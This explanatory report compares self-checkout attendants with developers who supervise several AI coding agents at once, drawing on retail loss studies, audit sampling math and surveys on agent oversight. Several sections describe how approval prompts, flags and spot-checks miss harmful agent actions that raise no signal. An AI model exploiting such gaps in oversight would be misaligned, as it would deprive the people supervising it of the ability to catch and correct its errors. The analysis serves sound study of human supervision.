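# How many automated lanes one person can oversee

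## What a self-checkout attendant does and how this resembles supervising AI agents

In many supermarkets, one attendant looks after about six self-checkout machines. Customers scan, bag and pay for their own shopping, while the attendant steps in when a machine stops and watches for goods leaving without payment. People who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, have begun to work in a similar way. One developer may have three or more agents writing software at once, and answers their questions while watching for mistakes. In both settings, someone has to decide how many automated units to put under one person. This report calls each unit, whether a checkout machine or an AI agent, a *lane*, and the person responsible for several lanes the *overseer*.

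The usual ratio of self-checkout machines to attendants is old and came with the business case for the machines. *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout*, an early study for ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that researches retail losses, describes one staff member overseeing four to six machines in the floor space of two ordinary checkouts. Respondents to the group's *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) thought five or six machines was the best number. Five or six was also the most common number for attendants who worked alone in its survey of attendants, *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). These figures reflect custom and opinion, and none was based on a count of what attendants miss.

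### One transaction, from scan to exit

A customer at a self-checkout is buying a bottle of wine and a pack of razor blades. When she scans the wine, the machine holds the sale until the attendant has checked her age. The attendant also has to remove the security tag from the razor blades. Law and store policy require these interruptions, so they occur however carefully she scans.

The barcode on a shopper's bread may not scan. Her grapes have no barcode, so she has to find them in an on-screen menu and may need help. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), an interview study of cashiers, explains that many machines require an employee's permission to delete an item scanned twice.

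The bagging area on many machines sits on a scale. The machine compares the weight added there with the expected weight of the item just scanned, and a mismatch can pause the sale. The customer may have bagged an item without scanning it, but she may also have only moved the bag, or the scale may have failed to register a loaf she did scan. Some retailers have switched off the weight check because it annoyed customers. This spares the attendant many interruptions, but the machine can no longer use weight to detect unscanned items.

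Other stores use cameras and software to compare the items she scans with the items she bags. The software can also check for goods still in the trolley. When it detects a likely missed scan, the machine may first prompt her to check or rescan, so that she can correct the mistake without the attendant. When she pays, a contactless payment can fail without her noticing. She may walk away believing she has paid, unless the machine alerts the attendant or an exit gate stays shut.

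A *flag* is a signal from the system that a person should look at a lane or approve an action. The age check, the tag, the weight mismatch, the suspected missed scan and the failed payment are all flags. An age check means only that the law requires someone to look, while a weight mismatch is evidence, often weak, that something is wrong.

### Answering flags and watching the rest

ECR Retail Loss divides the attendant's work into a reactive part, fixing problems as they occur, and a proactive part, preventing theft and error by being present and keeping watch. The reactive part is mostly answering flags. The proactive part matters because some losses trigger no flag.

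A weight check misses a customer who weighs grapes but selects carrots on the menu, because the weight is correct and only the price is wrong. It also misses items left in the trolley, which never reach the scale, and a cheaper product's barcode stuck over the real one, if the two products weigh about the same. Some stores have cameras that catch some of these cases. For the rest, the shop relies on the attendant happening to look, or on customers being deterred by the possibility.

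Answering flags takes time from watching because the attendant can stand at only one machine at a time. To check an identity card or clear a weight mismatch, she has to face one customer and one screen, usually with her back to some of the others. One attendant in an ECR Retail Loss survey worried that other customers "might be putting things in their bags" each time this happened.

Attendants also tend to put flags first when responding to them competes with watching for unscanned items. A flag stops a sale and keeps a customer waiting, and managers want the queue to move, so an attendant who neglects one hears about it within a minute or so. An unscanned item delays nobody. The retailer may learn of the loss only at the next stock audit, and the attendant who wasn't watching may never hear about it.

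The cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed also described uneven work, with long idle stretches and then rushes in which several machines needed attention at once. A rush brings more flags and more baskets to watch in the same few minutes, so an attendant who copes well on average may still see very little at the busiest time. Adding a seventh machine makes this worse because it raises more flags and spreads the remaining watching time over one more customer.

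### Base rate, false alerts and missed events

To see how flags relate to real problems, suppose 1,000 customers pass through the machines and 30 of them bag something they have not scanned. The *base rate*, the share of all transactions or actions in which something is really wrong, is then 3%. That is realistic for a shop. A 2026 University of Leicester study led by the criminologist Matt Hopkins found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of transactions. The other numbers in the example are invented.

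Say the detection system flags 70% of the transactions with a missed scan, and wrongly flags 10% of the 970 good ones. It then raises 21 correct flags and 97 *false alerts*, meaning flags raised when nothing is wrong. The attendant answers 118 flags, and about four in five lead to an honest customer with a correctly scanned basket. (Age checks and security tags would come on top. They take her time too, but they don't express a suspicion that could turn out false.)

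Now suppose that she finds the unscanned item in 17 of the 21 correct flags and waves the other four customers through. Another nine customers have an unscanned item but are not flagged, and she happens to spot one of them. Twelve customers therefore leave with goods they have not paid for. Each is a *missed event*, meaning an error, theft or harmful action that nobody stops, whether or not the system flagged it. The definition covers both accidents and theft, which is useful because retailers struggle to tell them apart. A detection system that reliably raises flags can still leave many missed events if the person answering them has stopped looking closely.

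If the base rate falls to 1% and the equipment stays the same, ten customers have an unscanned item. The system flags seven of them, along with 99 of the 990 good transactions. The attendant's workload hardly changes, at 106 flags, but more than nine in ten of them are now false. An attendant may therefore find flags less believable in a store where fewer customers leave items unscanned, even if the machines are identical.

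### AI agents and the two ways of supervising them

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot answers in text and leaves the user to decide what to do with the answer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case of supervising agents. A developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One session builds a website feature, one fixes a bug and one writes tests. The bug-fixing session stops with a question, and the developer answers it while the other two continue. Then the website session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and sends it a further request.

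Running several AI agents at once is no longer rare. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

In one common form of supervision, the agent proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file, and waits for the user to approve it. Each request for approval is a flag, most like the age check at a self-checkout, where the lane stops until an attendant approves the sale. Approval gives the user a chance to stop each harmful action before it happens, but it also interrupts them very often. And because the user sees the work in pieces, they may approve twenty commands, each harmless by itself, without noticing that together they solve the wrong problem.

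Under the other form, the user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong, which is closer to the attendant standing back and watching the whole area. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code tend to approve actions one by one, while experienced users more often let it work and interrupt it. The developers in the study by Long and colleagues watched for four signs that a session needed them: it had finished, it had a question, it had hit an error, or it was taking unusually long. They most often missed the questions and errors, and would return to a session to find it stuck. All four signs come from an agent that has stopped or slowed down, so an agent working smoothly towards a bad result shows none of them. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, describes the strain of not knowing what any one agent may be quietly getting wrong. An attendant with her back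 to five machines would feel a similar strain.

Many systems mix the two forms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, for most subscribers, an automated check would replace approval of each action. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the user hears about only some of the blocks. This makes Claude Code more like a self-checkout, where most sales go through without an employee looking at them.

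### What corresponds and what differs

| | Self-checkout | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | One machine, serving one customer at a time | One agent session, working on one task |
| Overseer | The attendant | The developer or other user running the agents |
| Flag | Age check, security tag, weight mismatch, suspected missed scan, failed payment | Request for approval, question, error, notice that work is finished |
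| Missed event | An unscanned item leaves the shop | A wrong or harmful action goes ahead |
| Speed | The pace of a person handling goods | Several times faster than a person can read |
| Length of task | Usually minutes | Seconds to hours |
| Understanding needed to judge an action | Compare the goods with the list on the screen | Follow the code and know what the task was for |
| Undoing harm | Easy before the customer leaves, hard afterwards; the loss is usually small | Usually possible; a few actions are permanent and may be very costly |
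| Independence of lanes | Customers mostly act separately | Agents may change the same files or rely on each other's results |

Retail evidence is useful for thinking about agents because of the similarities in the upper four rows. The differences in the lower five limit how far that evidence applies, and most of them suggest that an agent needs more supervision than a checkout machine.

A self-checkout attendant overseeing one machine could watch every item being scanned, but a developer overseeing one coding agent can read only a sample of its output as it is written. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), while an adult reads roughly five. An agent working at full speed therefore writes six to nine times faster than its overseer can read, and each additional agent reduces the share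 of the output the developer can read.

Agents' tasks also vary far more in length than checkout transactions. Anthropic found that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, which is no longer than a small basket might take. But by early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches exceeded 45 minutes. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest users generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Errors can grow over a long task, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start can build an hour of work on the misreading. At a checkout, a customer who fails to scan one item is no more likely to misprice the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that an agent has more room to misread what the user wants when there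 is less human oversight.

Judging a single action also takes more effort when the overseer is supervising coding agents. An attendant can usually check a bag by comparing its contents with the screen. To judge a change to a program, the overseer has to understand the program, remember what she asked for and work out what the change will do. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025), a programmer who started running several agents despite his doubts, describes the speed at which he can review results as the natural bottleneck.

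In both settings, whether harm can be undone is separate from how large it is. Once a customer has left with an unscanned item, the shop will probably never recover it, but the University of Leicester puts the average cost of a missed scan at €2.50. Most of what agents do is reversible, and Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample as apparently irreversible, but those few could do great harm. On Anthropic's severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores zero, deleting rows from a live database scores seven and leaking a company's entire source code scores ten. A retailer can budget for steady small losses, but someone overseeing agents with access to live systems has to worry about a single action that does more harm than all the others, so a count of missed events is less useful to her than to a shop.

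Finally, the lanes may affect one another. Customers at neighbouring machines are mostly strangers, though a few work in pairs to distract the attendant. Agents on the same project share files, and some can exchange messages and coordinate. Even without coordinating, one agent may change a file while another is relying on the old version. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. An overseer who reviews each agent's changes separately can find nothing wrong with either and still end up with a program that does not run.

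## Estimating how much passes the overseer unnoticed

A self-checkout system may raise few flags during a shift because customers scanned carefully or because it failed to detect unscanned items. The alert log looks the same either way, so a manager who keeps adding machines for as long as the attendant keeps up with her flags will never learn which is happening. Anyone setting a ratio of machines to attendants therefore first needs an estimate of missed events from a source other than the log.

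Twelve of the 1,000 customers in the invented shop left with goods they had not paid for. The log would show four of them as false alerts, because the attendant looked and waved them through, and would have no record of the other eight.

Retailers can also log fewer alerts without any change in what customers do. Two that supplied data for ECR Retail Loss's 2018 study had switched off their weight checks, mainly to reduce the number of alerts, and video of their machines still showed customers leaving items unscanned. Eighteen retailers surveyed for ECR Retail Loss's *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem* described walkaways as customers leaving without completing payment. These are harder to count because the customer may look like someone who has paid, both to staff and on camera.

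### What retailers have measured

Most estimates start from *shrinkage*, the stock a retailer has lost without a recorded sale, through theft, error or damage. The retailer uses its purchases and sales to calculate how much stock it should have, then subtracts what it actually counts. Many retailers count only once a year, so by the time a loss shows up, it is very hard to tell when or how it happened. Taylor (2016), in *Supermarket self-checkouts and retail theft*, lists the usual components as theft by outsiders, theft by staff, administrative error and fraud between companies, and notes that there is little consensus on which costs the most. Self-checkout losses are part of this total, and researchers have had to infer their size.

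An early study, Beck's *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (2011), combined case studies of retailers with a survey of employees and concluded that, on the data then available, the machines had little effect on shrinkage. Retailers were probably measuring little at the time, which may partly explain the finding. When Beck, a criminologist, returned to the question for ECR Retail Loss in 2018, some large retailers with thousands of machines agreed to take part but withdrew when they discovered that they had no useful figures on self-checkout losses. One participant recalled that everybody knew the machines had a cost but "no one had truly measured it", so the operations team could dismiss it.

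The 2018 study drew on 13 retailers with a combined turnover of €586 billion. Four of them could compare stores with and without fixed machines, which stand in one place and serve customers in turn, and all four had higher losses in the stores with machines. One grocer lost 0.52% of sales in those stores, a third more than the 0.39% it lost in the others. Another lost 1.27% in stores with machines and 0.67% in stores without. At the third grocer, losses were 52% higher in stores whose machines checked weight and 147% higher in stores whose machines did not, though only 32 stores had machines without the check.

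The fourth retailer did not sell groceries, and its losses were only 8% higher. It never had more than four machines in a store, and a supervisor watched them closely. This is the study's closest evidence on the ratio of machines to supervisors, but one retailer selling different goods is not enough to show that supervision kept its losses down.

Losses also rose with use. Two retailers supplied figures for about 2,000 stores, which ECR Retail Loss converted to an index. Stores that put just over 30% of their transactions through the machines scored 100, and the score climbed steadily to 121 for stores in the high 50s. Another index covered more than 2,500 stores belonging to a single retailer and sorted them by the number of machines:

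| Machines in the store | Loss index |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 to 3 | 121 |
| 4 to 6 | 142 |
| 7 to 10 | 153 |
| 11 or more | 158 |

The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. ECR Retail Loss presents the scores as an index but treats the gaps between them as basis points (0.01% of sales each). On an ordinary index, a score of 121 means losses are 21% higher than at 100. If the 21 points are basis points, they add 0.21% of sales to grocers' average loss of 0.67%, which makes losses 31% higher.

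The study's main estimate is that retailers lose about 1% of the value of goods that pass through fixed machines, so each 1% of sales taken this way adds about one basis point of shrinkage. Only part of this estimate comes from measurement. The two retailers without weight checks had sold €72 billion of goods through their machines. One used software and human reviewers to look for unscanned items on video, and the other had observers review every self-checkout transaction in 20 stores for a week. Together they found that unscanned goods made up 0.44% of self-checkout sales. These reviews did not count customers who selected the wrong item on the menu, such as carrots for grapes, or left without paying, so Beck raised the figure to 1%, relying on the other data, his interviews and his own experience. By this estimate, a store that takes half its sales through the machines would lose an extra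 0.5% of sales, which is three-quarters of average grocery shrinkage.

Matt Hopkins's study of June 2026, also for ECR Retail Loss, covered 39 retailers. According to the University of Leicester, losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) reports that stores with the machines lost 33% more on average than comparable stores without them. Missed scans were the most common cause, occurring in 1% to 4.8% of transactions. Customers picked the wrong product from the menu in about 0.2% of transactions, costing €1.50 each time. Walkaways were much rarer but cost €88 each, as much as 35 missed scans, so a shop that only counts incidents can misjudge where it is losing money.

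These newer figures suggest that the 2018 rule is too high, at least for the average retailer now. Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, reports that self-checkout accounts for 54% of transactions and 41% of sales in the stores that have it. Under the 2018 rule of one basis point for each 1% of sales through self-checkout, those stores should lose an extra 0.41% of sales, which would put their losses about 61% above the 0.67% average. The 33% that Hopkins found is roughly half a basis point for each 1%, close to the 0.44 from the video reviews. The comparison is crude because the 0.67% comes from a 2014 study of other retailers.

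Retailers may also have become better at preventing losses. The trade magazine Convenience Store reports that total losses were no higher in 2026 than in 2018, while The Grocer, also a trade magazine, reports that self-checkout losses had probably grown as a share of store sales. Both can be true if more sales now go through self-checkouts and losses elsewhere in the store have fallen.

### Error or theft

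All of these figures are for total losses, including honest mistakes, but The Grocer described the 22% as a rise in "loss through theft". The retailers in Hopkins's study gave estimates of theft's share of losses that ranged from 6% to 80%. If those shares applied to the rise, theft would account for roughly 1 to 18 of the 22 percentage points.

Journalists have treated surveys of shoppers in the same way. The Manc's *New survey reveals one in three shoppers admits to stealing at self-checkouts* covers a poll of more than 1,000 people, 63% of whom said they never failed to scan an item. The headline writer counted the others as thieves, but a shopper who once forgot to scan the bottled water under her trolley would have given the same answer as a thief.

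Researchers have stressed different causes of loss at different times. Beck and Hopkins studied shopping trips made between 2013 and 2015 and suggested that self-service lanes and payment apps encourage petty theft, according to ESM Magazine's *Report Suggests Self Service Checkouts Encourage Petty Theft In Retail*. In 2026 Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told reporters that "ordinary people making everyday mistakes" cause most of the loss. His statement is a judgement, and some retailers instead attribute 80% of the loss to theft.

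The goods that customers leave unscanned give his view some support. For the 2018 study, one British grocer listed 486,000 items that its audits had found unscanned over a year. The most common was the reusable carrier bag, followed by loose bananas and milk, and the top 20 products made up only 6% of the list. Thieves would presumably have concentrated on more valuable goods. Budweiser in 20-bottle packs ranked first by value, but the retailer thought the multiple barcodes on the packaging might be confusing customers.

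The direction of the errors, however, suggests that many were deliberate. At three retailers, 77% of the wrongly scanned items were missing from the bill and 23% were on it too many times. If honest mistakes went equally often in each direction, more than half of all the errors would need another explanation. But they may not, since it is probably easier to forget an item than to scan it twice. Most customers correct a missed scan when the screen prompts them, but this is weak evidence that the mistake was honest, because a thief who realised that the system had detected the item would do the same.

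Missed events can be counted without knowing whether each was a mistake or a theft, since the shop loses the goods either way, but the cause matters for predicting them. A shopper who is bad at finding barcodes will probably keep making mistakes at about the same rate, whereas a thief can learn when the attendant is looking elsewhere.

### Partial and full audits

A retailer can also look for missed events directly by checking customers' baskets. Staff check a few items in a *partial audit* and every item in a *full audit*. The 2018 study has results for both from Scan and Go, a system in which customers scan goods with a hand-held scanner as they walk round the shop.

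Five retailers supplied the results of 17 million partial audits, covering about one in eight of their Scan and Go trips. Staff found at least one error in 2.88% of the baskets. One grocer also carried out full audits on one in every 5,000 Scan and Go customers, chosen at random. Its staff found an error in 43.4% of these nearly 20,000 audits, fifteen times the rate in the partial audits.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Five retailers carried out the partial audits and only one carried out the full ones, and that one may have had less careful customers. It chose customers at random, while for partial audits software or staff may pick out the shoppers who look risky. If they picked well, the gap is smaller than it would have been with random selection. An item scanned twice also counted as an error. Staff will find it in a full audit, but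 someone who checks only a few items will rarely notice that one of them was charged twice. The 43.4% therefore includes some customers who had paid too much.

Larger baskets were more likely to contain an error. The full audits found errors in 26% of baskets with fewer than 15 items, 44% of those with 15 to 28, 54% of those with 29 to 56, and 68% of larger baskets. ECR Retail Loss plotted the chance of error against basket size, and its curve matches a 2% chance of error on each item. The chance of at least one error in n items is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which gives 33% for 20 items and 87% for 100. The curve is a little low for small baskets, since it gives only 25% for 14 items, while the audits found errors in 26% of all baskets with 14 or fewer.

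Beck and Hopkins's earlier study found a very different rate. ESM Magazine reports that retailers checked six million items from one million trips and found nearly 850,000 unscanned, or one item in seven. Audits aimed at suspicious customers might explain some of the difference, which is a good reason to prefer a random sample.

ECR Retail Loss also estimated the net loss from these errors, at 0.31% of Scan and Go sales on the partial audits and up to 4.68% on the full ones. The second figure is fifteen times the first, the same ratio as between the error rates, so it looks like the partial-audit loss scaled up by that ratio. That would assume that the average loss is the same for faulty baskets a partial audit misses as for those it catches. But a partial audit is more likely to catch a basket with many unscanned items, so the true loss was probably below 4.68%.

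The Scan and Go error rates don't carry over to fixed machines either. Customers buy less at fixed machines. According to Neerman's figures, the average self-checkout sale is worth about 60% of a sale at a staffed till. Customers also scan everything in one place, with an attendant nearby and sometimes a weight check.

### Why checking a few items finds so little

Sampling alone can account for most of the gap between the partial and full audits. If a trolley of 50 items contains one error, a member of staff who checks five items at random will find it one time in ten. If 43.4% of trolleys were like this, partial audits would find errors in about 4.3% of all trolleys, not far from the 2.88% that the five retailers reported. With 100 items in each trolley, five checks would find a single error one time in twenty, and the audits would find errors in about 2.2% of all trolleys.

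When a trolley of n items contains k errors and she checks m items, her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For 50 items this gives:

| Errors in the trolley | 5 items checked | 10 items checked | 25 items checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 97% |

Checking a few items is fairly likely to catch a customer who has left many unscanned, but unlikely to catch one who has missed a single item. To have a 90% chance of finding one unscanned item in a basket of 50, the overseer would have to check 45 of them.

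The 4.3% figure depends on the invented trolley, but the 2% error rate allows a similar test without it. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, checking five items would reveal an error in 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of baskets, whatever their size. The retailers found errors in less than a third of that share. Staff may have checked the items on top, or fewer than five, and they would have missed most double scans. The customers of those five retailers may also have made fewer errors.

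A retailer that knows how likely a partial audit is to catch a faulty basket can estimate the true error rate by dividing the rate the audit finds by that probability. If the audit catches one faulty basket in ten and finds errors in 2.88% of baskets, the estimated true rate is about 29%.

### Spot-checking an agent's work

If one step of a 50-step agent run is harmful, a developer who reads five steps at random has a one-in-ten chance of reading the harmful one. If she also fails to recognise three in ten harmful steps when she reads them, her chance of catching it falls to 7%. Even if she read half the steps, she would be more likely to miss it than to catch it.

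She can improve on these odds because the steps of an agent's run differ more than the items in a trolley. She can read every step that deletes data, spends money or sends something outside the company, and sample the rest. A mistake may also affect later steps, and reading one of those can lead her back to it. But sampling single steps is unlikely to reveal that the agent misunderstood the task at the start.

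To find out how often her agents go wrong, an overseer would do better to read some randomly chosen runs from start to finish. Reading five steps in each of ten runs takes about as long as reading all 50 steps of one. Either would help her estimate how often a single step is wrong, but only reading a whole run shows her whether it did what she asked.

However, full audits of agents take a long time. Coding agents can write six to nine times faster than a person reads, so an hour of uninterrupted output could take the overseer a whole working day to read. Ruling out rare harms also takes many audits. If she reads 100 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad runs could still be as high as about 3%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. To show that fewer than one run in 1,000 does serious harm, she would need about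 3,000 clean audits.

### Separating supervision from everything else

Even an exact figure for losses would not show how many machines one attendant can oversee, because retailers do not assign machines to stores at random. They are likely to put eleven in a large city store and two in a village shop, and the city store might lose more stock even without machines. ECR Retail Loss could not establish that the stores in its 2018 comparisons were otherwise alike, and it could not run a regression analysis, which might have adjusted for differences in size or location. Some store formats also had few stores without machines to compare with the others.

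This problem affects Hopkins's figures somewhat less. The 33% difference is between stores that Retail Customer Experience describes as comparable, though it adds that the effect varies widely with retailer, store format and customer demographics. The 22% rise is a change over time, so a store's size and location should matter less. But other things can change in a year. Theft may rise across the whole town, or the manager may cut staff while customers are still learning to use the machines.

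The bias can also go the other way. If a retailer does not install self-checkout in the stores that already have the most theft, data from the remaining stores will make the machines look safer than they are.

Installing the machines also changes several things at once. Customers scan the items instead of trained cashiers, and fewer employees may be standing near the exit. Having fewer staffed tills may prevent some losses, such as those from cashiers who deliberately don't scan their friends' items, and the 2018 estimates don't account for this. A difference of 33% between stores combines all of these effects with whatever a busy attendant misses.

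The number of machines in a store is a poor guide to the number per attendant. A store with twelve machines and two attendants has the same ratio as a store with six machines and one attendant. The figures for 2,500 stores count machines but not attendants, so losses could have risen from 121 to 158 on the index without any attendant having more machines to watch.

To measure the effect of supervision, a retailer could keep the same stores and machines, vary the number of attendants at random from shift to shift, and fully audit a random sample of baskets from each shift. If attendants missed errors more often when overseeing eight machines than when overseeing five, the retailer could attribute the difference to the number of machines per attendant.

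## Measuring how much work each lane creates

An attendant can watch for unscanned items only when not handling flags or answering customers' questions. Retailers can estimate that time more easily than the number of missed events, because they can count and time the interruptions. But ECR Retail Loss found in 2022 that retailers had no consistent way to measure this work, so most of the evidence comes from attendants' own accounts.

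The fullest source is the survey that Beck ran for the group that year. It covered 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers, mostly grocers, in Europe, the United States and Australia, and 67% of them had worked at the self-checkouts for more than a year. The sample is weaker than its size suggests. The retailers volunteered and circulated the questionnaire themselves, and one of them supplied 3,072 of the answers, so that company's machines and staffing rules could sway every overall percentage. Attendants also chose whether to reply, and those who felt overworked may have been more eager to respond, or too busy to do so.

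### Coping with more machines

Most attendants (59%) usually worked alone, and 38% of these had seven or more machines to watch. Of all the attendants surveyed, 37% said they could monitor their machines effectively, 38% said they could do so only when the area was not busy, and 25% did not feel able to monitor them all.

Of the attendants with one to four machines, 47% said they could monitor them all, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. So even among attendants with the fewest machines, 53% could not keep up, at least at busy times. Even if the number of machines caused the whole difference, cutting every attendant from nine machines to four would raise the share who could cope by only about 21 percentage points.

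One reason may be that the number of machines is a poor measure of work. Suppose one machine serves 30 customers an hour and another serves 10, and both flag one customer in five. The busy machine raises six flags an hour and the quiet one raises two, so an attendant with three busy machines has as many flags to answer as one with nine quiet machines.

Training made almost as much difference as the number of machines. Of the attendants who had been trained, 42% said they could cope, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. Part of that gap is probably due to when people work, because attendants who helped out only at busy times, when coping is hardest, were less likely to have been trained. But the length of training mattered too. Of those with a day or more, 53% said they could cope, compared with 35% of those with only an hour or so. Two stores with the same machines and the same flags may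 therefore need different ratios.

### What fills the time

Age checks were the most frequent interruption, and 62% of attendants said they happened many times an hour. The figure was 59% for security tags and 56% for weight alerts, many of which were probably false. More than half of attendants also dealt at least hourly with barcodes that would not scan, items that customers could not find on the menu, and contactless payments that failed. Retailers could prevent many of these last three problems with better packaging and clearer screens.

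The survey answer "many times an hour" is too vague to calculate with, because an attendant who does ten age checks an hour would choose it, and so would one who does 60. If each check takes 20 seconds, the first attendant spends about three minutes an hour on them and the second spends 20.

The survey also asked attendants to rank three parts of their job. Helping the shopper came first for 55%, responding to alerts for 27%, and preventing abuse of the system for 18%. Retailers that rely on attendants to notice theft are therefore relying on a task that most attendants don't rank first. About a third believed that customers deliberately left items unscanned at least once an hour, though attendants know only about the items they notice.

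Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 American cashiers, whose accounts help explain why some interruptions take much longer than others. Ten came through a workers' rights group and an online forum for retail workers, where complaints were likely. The researchers then recruited 12 more through a Facebook advertisement and heard much the same. Cashiers said that almost every conversation at the self-checkouts began with a problem, whereas work at an ordinary till was mostly routine. One cashier went to remove some lemons that a customer had rung up as organic. When she noticed two unscanned items in the customer's bag and asked about them, the customer swore at her, though the machine's log would probably show only a corrected price.

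At several retailers, attendants also audit Scan and Go customers, which is work that no machine in their area flags. ECR Retail Loss notes that even a partial audit can mean rescanning more than 60% of the shopping. It expects attendants to cut these audits short when customers at the fixed machines are waiting for help. If so, the audits will find the fewest errors when the store is busiest, and managers may wrongly conclude that customers scan more carefully at busy times.

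### Abuse from customers

About a third of attendants (32%) said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly, and those with more machines reported it more often. The link is weak, with a correlation of 0.19, so the number of machines accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. An attendant with more machines also serves more customers, and would meet more abusive ones even if each customer were no more likely to be abusive. How often attendants work at the self-checkouts seems to matter more. Of those who worked there every day, 44% reported frequent abuse, compared with 15% of those who worked there less often.

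In *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, Eom and Schneider (2024) studied staffing across whole stores. They used surveys of more than 14,000 workers at 135 large American service firms, collected by the Shift Project, a Harvard research group on hourly work. In stores with self-checkout, 29% of workers said there were always too few staff to get the work done, compared with 23% in stores without it. Where staff were always short, 25% said customers often or always bullied them, compared with 11% in other stores, and 26% said customers rarely or never treated them with respect, compared with 12%.

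These comparisons adjust for differences such as pay, age and job tenure, but they do not establish causation. Hostile customers may cause understaffing by driving workers away. Understaffing also explains only part of the link between self-checkout and hostility. Workers in stores with the machines were 12% more likely to report frequent bullying, but raising the share of understaffed stores from 23% to 29%, at the bullying rates above, would produce an increase of only about 6%. The rest may come from the machines themselves or from other differences between the stores. The Shift Project recruits through Facebook and Instagram, and many of its respondents stock shelves or serve food, so the figures describe stores with self-checkout rather than the attendant's job in particular.

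Hostility can also lead attendants to leave errors they have noticed uncorrected. The cashiers who spoke to Moradi and colleagues avoided accusing anyone of theft, partly because they feared violence, and stores often advised them not to intervene. Some blamed the machine so that the customer could pay without embarrassment. Others stayed close and offered help until a suspected thief gave up. Both methods take longer than clearing an ordinary flag, and an attendant with other customers waiting may let the person leave without paying for the item.

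### Five or six machines, or three

The survey's figures on how many machines lone attendants had, and how many all attendants thought they could manage effectively, show a clear mismatch:

| Machines | Lone attendants who had this many | Attendants who thought they could manage this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 28% | 53% |
| 5 or 6 | 34% | 31% |
| 7 or 8 | 22% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 16% | 6% |

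The ten companies that named a number for the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss agreed closely on five or six machines per person. Among attendants, 84% chose six or fewer, but most of those chose four or fewer, so the companies' rule is higher than the number most attendants think they can manage. The companies didn't necessarily follow the rule either. Some said one person could watch more machines where there were no weight checks, age-restricted goods or security tags, and one way to keep to the ratio was to close machines when the store lacked staff.

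All these numbers are judgements, not measured detection rates. An attendant who says she can manage six machines may mean only that she can keep the queue moving. People under pressure also have a reason to ask for help. In the 2022 survey, 96% thought more staff would be effective against losses, and 37% chose it as the best measure, more than twice the share for any other.

Everseen, which sells software that detects unscanned items on video, helped pay for the survey. At least 77% of attendants rated each of the six technologies on the questionnaire as effective, which suits Everseen. But the main finding was that attendants preferred more colleagues, which doesn't suit the company, so its funding probably didn't produce that result.

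Some American cities have now set a much lower ratio by law. CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* (2025) reports that the Californian city requires at least one employee for every three machines, with no other tasks that interfere with watching them. The ordinance also bans alcohol, tobacco and products with special anti-theft devices from self-checkout. This should prevent most instances of the two most common interruptions in the attendant survey, so three machines should create less work in Long Beach than in an ordinary supermarket.

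The lawyers Rosenquist and Stilley (2026) report in *From Long Beach to Providence* that Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, adopted almost identical rules in 2026. They credit a grocery workers' union, the UFCW, with leading the campaign for such laws. The number three looks more like the result of bargaining than of measurement. Rhode Island's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a ratio of one to three, but it requires one staffed till for every three self-checkout machines and does not limit how many machines an attendant may watch.

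Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed typically ran three AI agent sessions at once. The most a developer had tried was usually between three and eight, though one also sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. A developer who ran five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". As with the attendants, these numbers reflect what people find bearable and are weak evidence of how many mistakes they catch.

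### Less work, but more demanding

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Agents had reduced the workload of 83%, by their own account, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. Like the cashiers, they had handed over much of the routine work but still had to deal with the problems. Reviewing code they hadn't written was very demanding for 59%, and keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was for 58%. These too are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished the questionnaire suspiciously fast.

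How often an agent interrupts depends heavily on its user. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2%. A company that measures interruptions for one developer should therefore be wary of using the result to set another developer's limit, even if both do the same kind of work.

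### What to record for each lane

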